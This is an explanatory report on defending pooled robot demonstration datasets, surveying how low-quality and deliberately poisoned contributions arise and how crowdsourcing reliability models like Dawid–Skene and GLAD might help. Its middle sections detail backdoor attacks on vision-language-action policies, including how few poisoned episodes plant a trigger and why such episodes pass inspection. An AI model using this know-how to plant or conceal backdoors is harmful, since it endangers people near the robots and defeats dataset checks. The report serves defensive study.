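# Defending pooled robot demonstration datasets against poisoned and low-quality contributions

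## How pooled robot datasets are built and how contributions go wrong

Robots increasingly learn physical tasks by imitating recordings of people performing them. These recordings are slow and expensive to make, so developers combine recordings from many laboratories, companies, hobbyists and paid workers into one training set, called a *pooled dataset*. Each *contributor* (a person, laboratory or company that supplies recordings) therefore has some influence over how robots trained on the dataset behave. Most faults in pooled data are accidental, such as clumsy movements or mislabelled tasks. But a contributor could also deliberately add recordings to make a robot misbehave, which security researchers call data poisoning.

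Other fields have long worked with contributors they cannot fully trust. In crowdsourced labelling, online workers tag images or text for pay; in citizen science, volunteers classify galaxies or report bird sightings. Both fields have developed quality controls that might also suit robot data, depending on what a robot recording contains and how a robot learns from it.

### What a robot learns from

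The basic unit is the *demonstration*, or *episode*, which is one recorded performance of a task. Usually a person produces it by teleoperation, steering a robot with hand controllers while a computer records what happens. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical episode, which contains three synchronised camera streams, depth information, camera calibration, the robot's state, the commands it received 15 times a second, and a written instruction. The episodes in that dataset average about 17 seconds, or some 250 recorded steps.

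A *policy* is the trained model that turns observations and instructions into robot actions. The standard way to train one from episodes is *behavioural cloning*. As Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*, the model receives the camera images and robot state from one moment, predicts the next action, and compares the prediction with what the human operator actually did. Training then adjusts the model to shrink the difference. In its simplest form the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

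$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i,\ell_i)-a_i\right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $o_i$ is the observation at step $i$, $\ell_i$ the instruction, $a_i$ the recorded action, and $N$ the number of steps in the whole pool. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the recorded action was sensible. Every step also carries the same weight, so unless the developer reweights the sources, a contributor's pull on the policy grows with the amount of data they supply, and an episode that someone uploads five times counts five times.

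Many current policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers usually build them on a model that has already learned from images and text, so the policy starts with some knowledge of objects and words. The VLA that Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) present in *SmolVLA* has 450 million parameters, which is small for the type, and predicts 50 actions at a time. Its loss is a variant known as flow matching:

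$$\mathcal{L}^{\tau}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)-(\epsilon-A)\right\rVert^2\right],\qquad A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$$

Here $A$ is the recorded sequence of actions, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the two are blended, and $o$ is the features the model extracts from the images, instruction and robot state. The network $v_\theta$ takes the blend as input and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the recorded actions. On the robot, it starts from pure noise and turns it into usable actions in ten steps. This loss is more elaborate than a squared error on actions, but it still trains the model to reproduce the recorded actions.

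### Who supplies the data and who checks it

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known institutional pool, which combines 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and contains more than a million episodes on 22 kinds of robot. The pooling work it describes is mostly conversion. The team put all the data into one file format and, for training, reduced each dataset to one camera view and a seven-number action covering the position and angle of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper. In effect, each laboratory was left to judge the quality of its own episodes. Even after conversion, some datasets express actions as positions and others as velocities, and the team did not align their coordinate frames, so the same action vector can produce very different motions on different robots.

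DROID controlled more of the process in advance. Fifty collectors at 13 institutions used identical robot arms and cameras and followed a shared protocol over 12 months. Collectors listed the possible tasks in each scene, and software picked the next one at random, which kept them from repeating the easy ones. The software also occasionally prompted them to move a camera or change the lighting. Collectors graded their own episodes, marking about 76,000 as successes and about 16,000 as failures, and the release includes both. The dataset stores an identifier for each collector, so users can look for patterns in a collector's episodes.

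Newer institutional collections match or exceed these in size. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), which documents the training data of a robot model, lists more than a million episodes for AgiBot World, over 310,000 for RoboMIND 2.0 and about 3,590 hours for ABC-130K. The model's developers drew on all three, and took nearly 159,000 records from AgiBot World alone before filtering. Because pooled datasets are reused in other pools this way, a fault that one organiser fails to catch can spread well beyond the original dataset.

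Open community uploads have grown faster still. Many go to the Hub, the public repository of the AI company Hugging Face. The company also maintains LeRobot, a free software library for recording and training. According to Hugging Face's *The physical-AI data loop* (2026), the number of robotics datasets on the Hub rose from 1,000 in early 2025 to 60,000 in mid-2026. *LeRobot* (2026) reports that more than half of the contributed datasets use one family of low-cost arms, the SO-10X. Contributors record at home or in a laboratory and upload directly, and whoever wants to train on the data does the main checking afterwards.

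For SmolVLA, Shukor and colleagues selected 481 community datasets, containing 22,900 episodes in total, by robot type, number of episodes, overall quality and frame coverage. Some datasets had no written instructions, some had a placeholder such as "task desc", and others had a single word such as "Hold" or "Up". The team gave a vision-language model sample frames from each dataset along with the original text and had it write a short task description. They also sorted the cameras by hand, because a label such as "images.laptop" could refer to a view from above, from the side or from the robot's wrist. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025) lists further faults: single-frame episodes, data files that someone had deleted without updating the index, and different action formats for the same model of robot. It recommends a recording checklist, but contributors don't have to follow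 it.

Rewriting the instructions might also remove a word that an attacker had planted in them, but Shukor and colleagues were cleaning up noise and did not test this step on poisoned data. A planted word could survive because the rewriting model was given the original text. The evidence is better for ordinary noise. Pretraining on the cleaned community data raised SmolVLA's average success on three real-robot tasks from 51.7% to 78.3%, so data of this quality is well worth having. Later work has gone further with community data, including *MolmoAct2* (2026), which uses 1,222 community datasets from 377 users.

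Since the summer of 2026, companies have also been paying the general public for footage. On 23 September Maniformer, a Chinese company that collects and sells robot training data, opened a platform where people accept a task and wear a recording device while doing it in a shop, warehouse, factory or home. Red Star News, in *让普通人给机器人喂数据* (2026), reported 20,000 registered users and 13,000 submissions after a month's trial. Maniformer pays by the length of footage that passes review. Automatic processing cuts stretches where the hands leave the picture, the worker rests, a movement breaks the rules or the worker deliberately repeats a movement. Contributors must register under their real names. In August the American robot maker Figure started a similar scheme, Index, in which people film their chores with a phone. Figure says that pretraining on the footage raised its robots' success in 30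 unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%.

Most of this footage shows no robot, so software estimates the path of the hands from the video. That estimate stands in for the recorded robot action, so the quality of the data depends partly on its accuracy. In *觅蜂姚卯青：具身数据一定会向头部企业收敛*, Maniformer's chairman, Yao Maoqing, told Shen that weak suppliers are off by several centimetres, while leading buyers ask for errors of no more than 7 millimetres, and some ask for 5. He also said that buyers expect footage sold as 60 frames a second to average at least 59.98. These are commercial acceptance tests, and the supplier itself reports how well it meets them.

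### Causes of bad contributions

**Lack of skill.** *Learning Where it Matters* (2026) compared novice and expert teleoperators and found that demonstration quality depended on the operator's skill and affected the success rates of the trained policies. A success mark is a poor guide to demonstration quality. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained four policies to move blocks, each on 100 demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80% contained pauses and detours. At 80%, the wrist's path in the demonstrations was on average 21.5 centimetres longer than in the clean set. The resulting policy's path was 19.4 centimetres longer than that of the policy trained on the clean set, so it reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. Time to complete the task rose from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds.

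Skill also changes with practice. Six of Maniformer's operators went from roughly 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 within five to seven weeks. If an organiser rates contributors only once, at the start, those ratings will soon be out of date.

**Faulty equipment** can make a good operator look clumsy. When the same team added a 200-millisecond delay to the controls in a simulated reaching task with a 2-centimetre target, average completion time doubled from about 13 to 26 seconds, because operators overshot, waited and corrected. Scoring those operators on smoothness would have penalised them for the delay.

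Other equipment faults are invisible on video. If a joint sensor has the wrong zero point, the movement looks normal but the recorded joint angles are off. Maniformer added fixed errors of this kind to 75 of 100 demonstrations of a test-tube handover. The resulting policy succeeded in 66.7% of trials in the precise phase, about the same as the 63.3% for a policy trained on entirely clean data. When the remaining 25 demonstrations had errors too, success fell to 26.7%. There were only 30 trials per policy, but that drop is unlikely to be chance (the 95% interval runs from about 15 to 59 points). The 25 sound demonstrations therefore protected the policy from this fault in the other 75, and Maniformer suggests this was probably because the policy relied more on its cameras than on its joint readings. This is evidence about noise, though, and an attacker could choose errors that the cameras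 can't correct.

**Wrong instructions.** The text attached to an episode can be wrong, as in the community datasets, and so can an organiser's directions to operators. A block-picking test by the Maniformer team shows how much damage wrong directions can do even when no one makes a visible mistake. The robot had to pick up a block placed outside its initial field of view, using whichever arm was nearer. The team recorded demonstrations under three protocols, fine-tuned the same VLA, π0.5, on each set, and ran each resulting policy 30 times.

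| How the operator worked | Policy chose the correct arm | Policy picked and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Had the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Had the robot's view, and first made the robot lean over to look | 100% | 60% |

With two arms to choose from, 50% is chance level. In the first protocol, the operator always reached correctly, but the recordings did not show the reason for the choice. The images before the reach looked the same whether the block lay to the left or to the right, so any policy trained on them could only guess, and more episodes of the same kind would not have helped. In the middle protocol, operators shared the robot's view but acted on what they already knew, and policies trained on their data still did no better than chance. Results improved when operators made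 the robot look before it reached. *机器人低质数据泛滥* (Peng, 2026) brought the 50% and 100% figures to a wider audience but left out the middle protocol, so readers could easily conclude that a shared view is enough. The test covers one task and one policy, though the 47-point gap between the last two protocols is far outside the trial-to-trial variation.

**Padding and duplication for pay.** Where organisers pay by the hour, contributors have a reason to record the easiest task repeatedly. Yao confirmed to Peng an industry story that a company bought a million hours of data and could use only 10 to 20% of it. He partly blamed suppliers who collect data before asking what buyers need, and said that footage of people folding clothes had flooded the market. His own platform claims that over 95% of its data gets used, but that figure covers only the data left after the automatic cuts, so the two figures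 are not comparable. Ant Lingbo, a Chinese developer of robot models, told Peng (2026), in *机器人，吃不了“粗粮”*, that it stopped buying ready-made data in bulk in early 2025 and now specifies what its suppliers should record. Its chief executive said that some models with three or five times as much training data do worse on certain tasks because the data is so unevenly distributed.

**Sabotage.** The same article likens repetitive, low-quality data to poisoning the robot, but in the security sense poisoning is deliberate. The cruder form aims to make the policy worse at everything, for instance with episodes whose actions don't match their instructions. If it works, the robot fails more often in ordinary testing, so the organiser knows something is wrong but may not know who caused it.

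A **backdoor** is behaviour that a policy shows only when a *trigger* is present. Otherwise, the policy appears to work normally. The trigger can be a word in the instruction, an object on the table, a mark in the image or a pose of the robot. For example, a policy might put cups on a shelf correctly in every test and drop them only when a certain sticker is in view.

The loss function helps explain why poisoning with a trigger differs from noise. When good and bad actions are recorded in the same situation, a policy trained with squared error learns roughly their average, so if 2% of the episodes are bad, the good ones dominate. But honest episodes do not contain the trigger, so nearly all the actions recorded in situations with the trigger are the attacker's, however small the *poisoning rate* (the share of the training data that is poisoned). The documented admission checks for these pools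 look for recordings that are broken, empty, repetitive or badly performed, so they can miss a poisoned episode that has none of these faults.

### One recording, several right answers

Labelling projects control quality largely by asking several people the same question. For example, three workers might each say whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The organiser can also get some idea of who tends to be wrong from how the workers disagree, even without knowing any of the correct answers.

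Pooled robot datasets seldom contain repeated recordings that can be compared, because a contributor usually records each episode once, in a scene that nobody else has. DROID's organisers chose this approach because a policy trained on many different scenes works better in a new one. Their collectors typically changed scenes after at most 100 episodes or about 20 minutes of recording, and the dataset covers 564 scenes. Recording everything three times would have increased the data from 350 hours to more than 1,000 and added very little variety.

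Even if several people did repeat the same task in the same scene, their actions might differ and still be right. One person reaches around a bottle on the left and another on the right. Both succeed, but the average of their paths goes through the bottle. Flow matching and related methods are appealing partly because they can represent both routes. An organiser who treated departure from the majority as a sign of error would mark down a good left-handed operator and learn little about an attacker who moved in the usual way.

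People's judgements are easier to compare once an episode has been recorded. Khazatsky and colleagues had up to three crowd workers independently write an instruction for each DROID episode to vary the wording. An organiser could use the same arrangement to compare answers to a fixed question, such as whether the robot completed the task or whether the instruction fits the video. This should catch mislabelled episodes, but the workers would probably have approved the demonstrations from the first block-picking protocol, in which the operator chose the right arm every time.

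## How a few poisoned demonstrations plant a hidden trigger

An attacker plants a backdoor by contributing episodes in which a trigger appears together with the behaviour they want the robot to learn. Researchers have backdoored a real robot arm with as few as three poisoned episodes among several hundred. How well the attack works depends on the behaviour, because making a robot fail is much easier than making it complete a different task. It also depends on whether the attacker can only supply data or can also interfere with training.

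### Why a policy learns the trigger

A policy trained with squared error averages the actions recorded in the same situation, so a trigger works best if honest episodes never contain it. If honest contributors recorded $h$ steps with the trigger present and the attacker recorded $m$, the best prediction is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{h\,a_{\text{honest}}+m\,a_{\text{attacker}}}{h+m}$$

If the trigger is an invented word, $h$ is zero and only the attacker's action remains. If the trigger is a common object that appears in ten honest steps for every poisoned one, the attacker's action gets a weight of 1/11.

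The formula describes a policy that fits the data perfectly. Real training approaches that point in many small steps, each of which follows the gradient of the loss. With a poisoning rate $\rho$, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=(1-\rho)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}}$$

At a rate of 1%, the poisoned episodes have little effect on any one training step. But as the policy improves at its ordinary tasks, its error on the clean episodes shrinks, while its error on the poisoned ones stays large until it has learned the trigger. The trigger is also easy to learn because a single word or mark predicts the attacker's action every time, whereas an ordinary task requires the policy to find the right object, judge its distance and time the grasp. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, call this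 a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

The planted actions need to follow a pattern too. In *State Backdoor* (2026), Guo, Jiang and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the episodes for five real-robot tasks and trained SmolVLA on the data. With the trigger present, the robot failed in about 90% of trials when the planted actions were wrong in a consistent way, and in about 71% when they were random. Its success rate without the trigger was also lower with random actions, at about 75% compared with 91%. *BadVLA* (2025) includes a more extreme case, in which researchers paired a visual trigger with random actions and mixed these examples into ordinary training data. The policy then failed every task with or without the trigger, which makes the attack sabotage rather than a backdoor.

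### Changing the actions or only the images

In *changed-action poisoning*, the attacker pairs the trigger with actions that are wrong for the task. Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested this in *!Imperio, smolVLA* on a low-cost SO-101 arm that had to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. They trained three SmolVLA policies on 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. The poisoned episodes paired an instruction containing an invented trigger word with actions that held the arm in one fixed position. Each policy made 30 attempts with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word.

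| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

The unpoisoned policy also did much worse when the trigger word was present, probably because it had never seen an instruction like that. The fair measure of one poisoned episode's effect is therefore the drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, not from 50%. That drop is still large, but the policy's predicted movements stayed close to normal, so it had not learned to hold the attacker's position. With three poisoned episodes, the arm locked into a fixed position, as the attackers intended. Bühler and Schutera trained only one policy on each dataset, so their results don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

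*Clean-label poisoning* alters the observations but leaves the recorded actions correct. Kalra and colleagues tried it in a simple driving game, where the policy sees a small image and chooses between accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. They added a small coloured patch to some of the images where the demonstrator was accelerating. Accelerating was reasonable in those images, but the policy learned to associate it with the patch. With 2.31% of the dataset altered, the policy accelerated in 96.45% of images that contained the patch, compared with 30.8% for a policy trained on clean data. Its mean reward in normal driving was 839, against 841 for the clean policy, so an ordinary performance test would have missed the backdoor.

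Clean-label poisoning can only trigger an action that a demonstrator had good reason to take, so it cannot teach the policy a new movement. But a normal action at the wrong moment can do a lot of damage. In one test, Kalra and colleagues let the attacker show the patch in 100 steps of each drive. Mean reward fell only from 833 to 795 when the attacker chose the steps at random. It fell to about −4,700 when the attacker chose moments at which the policy strongly favored a different action, although results varied widely between drives.

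The attacker in this experiment could edit images anywhere in the dataset, while a contributor to a pool controls only their own episodes. The game also has only five possible actions, whereas a robot arm's actions are continuous. A similar effect on a robot is reasonable to expect, but the experiment does not measure it.

### What a contributor can do without control of training

In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can add episodes to a dataset but knows nothing about the model and has no influence on its training. Their attack, GoBA, uses an ordinary-looking object as the trigger. They tested it in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Human operators recorded episodes by steering the simulated arm to pick up a box with a toxic-material label and put it at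 the side of the table, regardless of the instruction.

The poisoned episodes made up 10% of the training data. With the box in the scene, the VLA π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of trials, and OpenVLA, an older model, did so in 58.4%. Both almost always failed the instructed task. Without the box, they performed about as well as models trained on clean data. Most contributors could not supply a tenth of a large pool, but reaching that share of a small dataset takes few demonstrations. LIBERO has 50 clean demonstrations per task, so five or six poisoned ones are enough.

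An attacker who wants to trigger only a single action needs far fewer poisoned demonstrations. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to open its gripper when a coloured mark appeared in the image, which would make it drop whatever it was holding. Their attacker could alter a few episodes but had no access to the model or the training code. The lowest poisoning rate was 0.31%, or about one or two of the dataset's 432 simulated episodes. At that rate, the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second in 98.67% of trials, averaged over three training runs. Without the mark, the policy kept about 99% of its normal success rate.

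Trigger words were much less reliable in the same experiment. At 0.31%, a word in the instruction worked in 31% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 53 points across the three runs. The word must therefore have worked more than 90% of the time in one run and hardly ever in the other two. At 1.25%, by the same arithmetic, it worked in two runs and failed in one. So when very few episodes are poisoned, chance differences in training may determine whether a text trigger works. This is a reason for caution about Bühler and Schutera's result with three episodes, although they used a different model and planted a different behaviour.

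The visual trigger also depended on its position in the image. When Xu and colleagues moved the mark from the corner, where it had been in training, to the centre, it worked in only 0.5% of trials. They then used a small cube as the trigger for a real arm, and the cube's position in the image shifted whenever the camera moved. With 4% of episodes poisoned, the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials.

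In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make VLAs perform a complete task of the attacker's choosing when a trigger word and a trigger object appeared together. At a poisoning rate of 4%, three VLAs completed the attacker's task in 75%, 52% and 48% of simulated trials. On the set with the longest tasks, the rates were 19%, 21% and 44%. A real robot arm completed the attacker's task half the time.

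Guo and colleagues' State Backdoor attack uses the arm's starting pose as the trigger, so it requires no strange word or object. For each of five tasks, they collected 100 real episodes and poisoned ten. Across five types of policy, the robot failed in about 90 to 98% of trials that started from the trigger pose. Some of those failures would have happened anyway, as the unpoisoned policies failed in up to 20% of ordinary trials. An attacker needs only a contributor's access to poison the data, but someone must later put the robot into the pose. Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician, who would have a normal reason to adjust the arm.

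*Fox in the Henhouse*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attack that requires no direct access to the dataset. It targets reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards through trial and error. Developers often download ready-made agents for their policy to practise with, and the attacker supplies one of these. The agent makes only legitimate moves, but its behaviour gradually rewards the other policy for bad habits. With 3% of the training data corrupted this way, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time at its peak and cut the victim's returns by 80%. The method does not carry over directly to behavioural cloning, which has no rewards to exploit. GoBA is the closer parallel for pooled demonstrations, because its poisoned episodes also consist entirely of movements the robot could legitimately make.

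### What control of training adds

Some of the most successful attacks in this literature require more access than a contributor has. *BadVLA* assumes an attacker who trains the model on the victim's behalf, for example as a paid service. The attacker first changes the part of the model that processes images, so that images with the trigger produce very different internal features than images without it, and then trains the rest of the model on clean data only. In simulation, the method reached average attack success rates of 96 to 98%, depending on the trigger. Screening every episode in the pool would not stop this attack, because the attacker tampers with the model during training.

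In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also gave their attacker access to the model and control of training. For their main test, they replaced five of 500 simulated demonstrations with episodes in which the robot put a cup on a plate regardless of the instruction. They used the model's internal responses to design the trigger object, and during training they updated separate sets of parameters for clean and poisoned episodes. They compared this attack with GoBA, which they ran at the same 1% poisoning rate with ordinary training on the mixed data.

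| Policy | Completed the attacker's task (trigger present) | Failed the original task (trigger present) | Completed the original task (no trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0% | 5.6% | 97.6% |
| GoBA with ordinary training | 7.6% | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 86.4% | 96.2% | 95.2% |

A contributor to a pool would face ordinary training, where five poisoned episodes could spoil the robot's task whenever the trigger appeared but could seldom make the robot complete a different task. The backdoored policy also seemed to do worse than the clean policy when the trigger was absent, which might reveal the attack. However, the clean policy's 97.6% figure comes from published tests that may have used a different procedure.

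Huang and colleagues broke the movement into stages to see where GoBA failed. The robot nearly always approached the trigger object, but in about half of all trials it lifted the object but never released it properly. Five demonstrations apparently taught it where to go but not how to finish the movement. One likely reason is interference from the clean data, since in ordinary training the gradients from clean and poisoned episodes conflicted in 68% of the team's comparisons.

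Separate parameters reduce that interference, but they require training code that distinguishes poisoned episodes from clean ones, which a contributor cannot arrange. It is less clear whether a contributor could design the trigger object. The robot completed the attacker's task in 68.8% of trials with the specially designed object and a single shared set of parameters, but in only 20.4% with an ordinary object and all the special training. An outsider who could study a publicly released model might therefore gain part of the advantage without controlling the victim's training. This is an inference, because the attacker in the experiment always had access to the model.

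The full method also worked on a real arm with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. With the trigger present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the original task in 72 of 80, although it also failed 40% of the time without the trigger.

### Does the number or the share of poisoned episodes matter?

Research on language models suggests that a larger pool may be no safer from poisoning, although security papers usually report a poisoning rate, which implies that it is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger that made the model produce gibberish, but 100 were not. The largest models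 were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The robot experiments described here do not settle the question. Each of them keeps the size of the dataset roughly fixed, so the number of poisoned episodes and their share rise together. Bühler and Schutera themselves call it an open question whether the language-model result holds for larger robot datasets. The experiments without control of training do suggest that the planted behaviour matters at least as much as the rate:

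| Experiment | Poisoned episodes | Planted behaviour | How often it appeared with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, visual trigger | 1 or 2 of 432 | Open the gripper | 98.67% |
| Bühler and Schutera | 3 of 323 | Hold one position | Robot failed in all 90 trials |
| GoBA, as rerun by Huang and colleagues | 5 of 500 | Complete another task | 7.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 4% | Complete another task | 48–75% |
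| Zhou and colleagues | 10% | Complete another task | 58–97% |

The rows cover different models and tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, one or two poisoned episodes were enough to plant a single action, while attacks that targeted a complete task reached high success only when a much larger share of the demonstrations was poisoned.

To separate number from share, an experimenter could keep three poisoned episodes and increase the clean ones from 300 to 3,000 and then 30,000. The length of training would need care. If each of $S$ training updates draws $b$ recorded steps at random from a pool of $N$, of which $m$ are poisoned, the expected number of times that training uses a poisoned step is

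$$E=S\,b\,\frac{m}{N}$$

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs made one pass through the data, so $S$ grew with $N$ and the number of poisoned examples alone determined $E$. Robot developers often choose a fixed number of updates instead, such as 200,000 for Guo and colleagues and 15,000 for Xu and colleagues. With $S$ fixed, a larger pool dilutes the poison, so the share of poisoned examples matters again. Whether the number or the share matters for robots may therefore depend partly on how long the developer trains, though this is inferred from the arithmetic rather than shown by an experiment.

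It matters a great deal to an organiser whether an attack depends on the share of poisoned episodes or only on their number. Bühler and Schutera applied their rate of about 1% to the 22,900 community episodes behind SmolVLA and estimated that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned ones. In a pool of a million episodes, the same rate would mean 10,000, which a contributor would struggle to slip in unnoticed. If only the number matters, three episodes might be enough in either pool, and at 15 seconds each they would take less than a minute to record.

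Most of these experiments also poison the data used for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, whereas developers often pretrain on a large pooled dataset and then fine-tune on their own episodes. That fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened one in a language model. In Huang and colleagues' simulated test, 5,000 further updates on clean demonstrations lowered the attacker's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%.

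### What an inspector would see

Some of these episodes would be easy to catch. Bühler and Schutera's episodes contain a scene that never changes, a command to hold one position and a nonsense word in the instruction. Anyone who watched one would probably discard it as a failed recording.

The DropVLA and State Backdoor episodes are harder to spot. Both attacks alter the recorded actions of existing demonstrations, so the video can still show a robot doing its job properly. A reviewer who watched only the video could miss the mismatch between the commands and the motion that follows, but software that compared the two should in principle be able to find it.

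In GoBA, human operators really performed the movements, so there is no such mismatch. The arm moves smoothly, grasps the box and puts it down, but the instruction asks for a can of soup in the basket. A reviewer who compared the instruction with the video could notice this, but wrong instructions are so common in community datasets that it would probably pass for a labelling mistake. Comparing the movement with other demonstrations would not settle the matter either, because Zhou and colleagues point out that there are many valid ways to complete the same task. The trigger may also be hard to see. In one of their tests, an object shrunk to a thousandth of its original volume worked about as well as the full-sized one, at 52% against 49%.

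Rewriting the instruction to describe what the robot actually does with the box might help more than removing an odd word, because the episode would then be a correctly labeled demonstration of a different task. However, the automatic rewriting for SmolVLA used sample frames from each dataset, so it could easily miss a few unusual episodes. More thorough rewriting might remove a backdoor like GoBA's, but this has so far only been inferred.

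Checking that demonstrations are physically valid would not necessarily catch poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues kept a poisoned demonstration only if the robot completed the attacker's task and replaying the recorded actions confirmed that they worked. These episodes would therefore pass if a dataset organiser ran the same two checks. The robot can also look competent while the backdoor is active. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, shows a GoBA-trained policy that approaches, grasps and carries the wrong object in a coherent movement.

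An inspector would find the least wrong with clean-label episodes. The instruction fits the video, the commands match the motion and the task succeeds. The only oddity is a mark in the image, which could pass for part of the room. But the evidence for this kind of poisoning comes from a driving game. In every data-only attack on robot arms described above, the recorded actions were wrong.

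## Estimating reliability from agreement between annotators

*Redundancy* means having several people independently answer the same question. A majority vote gives their answers equal weight, while a *reliability model* estimates how much to trust each person from the pattern of agreement and weights their answers accordingly. Reliability models work well against careless annotators, but someone who answers most items honestly can earn a high rating and then use it to get a few false answers accepted.

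### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard reliability model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their model has three sets of unknowns: the true label of each item, the share $\pi_k$ of items whose true label is $k$, and an error table for each annotator. The entry $\theta_{jkl}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. A lenient reviewer of robot episodes might have this table:

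| What happened | Reviewer answers "success" | Reviewer answers "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 95% | 5% |
| Robot failed | 30% | 70% |

This reviewer is 14 times as likely to answer "failure" when the robot failed as when it succeeded, but only about three times as likely to answer "success" when it succeeded as when it failed. A "failure" answer is therefore strong evidence and a "success" answer is much weaker, a difference that a single accuracy score would not show.

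If the organiser knew the true labels, they could fill in the tables by counting. If they knew the tables, they could calculate how likely each label was. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at each item's label, usually based on the votes. If four of five reviewers say an episode succeeded, its probability of success is 0.8.
2. Fill in each annotator's table by counting as though the guesses were right. The episode above counts as 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure. With $p_i(k)$ as the current probability that item $i$ has label $k$, and $y_{ij}$ as annotator $j$'s answer, the entry is

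$$\theta_{jkl}=\frac{\sum_i p_i(k)\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i p_i(k)}$$

where the sums cover the items that $j$ answered. The average of $p_i(k)$ over all items gives $\pi_k$.

3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label:

$$p_i(k)\propto \pi_k\prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation (EM). Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure", although it can settle on the best solution near its starting point rather than the best overall.

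The tables deal with several kinds of bad annotator automatically. If someone always answers "success" or guesses at random, both rows of their table are the same, so their answers don't affect the result. Someone who always gives the wrong answer is as useful as a perfect annotator, because the calculation reverses their answers. Space Warps, a citizen-science project that searches for gravitational lenses, keeps a similar table for each volunteer.

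The method is still in use, including for automated annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes its use to merge the labels of two language models, starting from 400 human-labelled examples. The human labels matter because a disagreement between two annotators shows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

### Item difficulty and different kinds of skill

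An annotator who happens to get the hard items will look worse than one who gets the easy ones. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, addressed this with a model called GLAD, which gives each annotator $i$ a skill $\alpha_i$ and each item $j$ an easiness $\beta_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

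With a skill of 2, an annotator is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1, but only 55% of the time on one with easiness 0.1. A negative skill means the annotator tends to give the wrong answer. GLAD estimates skill, easiness and labels together with a version of EM. Organisers can also include gold questions, whose answers they already know, and hold those labels fixed to improve the other estimates.

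Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 annotators labelling 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but an 11.2% error for majority voting makes sense only if the ratio was reversed. The result therefore shows how much GLAD helps when a few experts work among many weak annotators. The gain was smaller on real data. When 20 online workers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, GLAD was right 78% of the time and majority voting 72%.

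The team also added simulated adversaries who tended to give the opposite of the true label. GLAD detected and reversed their answers, while the accuracy of majority voting fell steeply. But these adversaries lied consistently. GLAD would still assign a high positive skill to someone who lies on one item in a hundred, so it would not reverse the lie.

People can also be good at different things. In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) describe each image by a list of features $x_i$ and each annotator by the weight $w_j$ they put on each feature, a threshold $\tau_j$ for answering yes, and a noise level $\sigma_j$:

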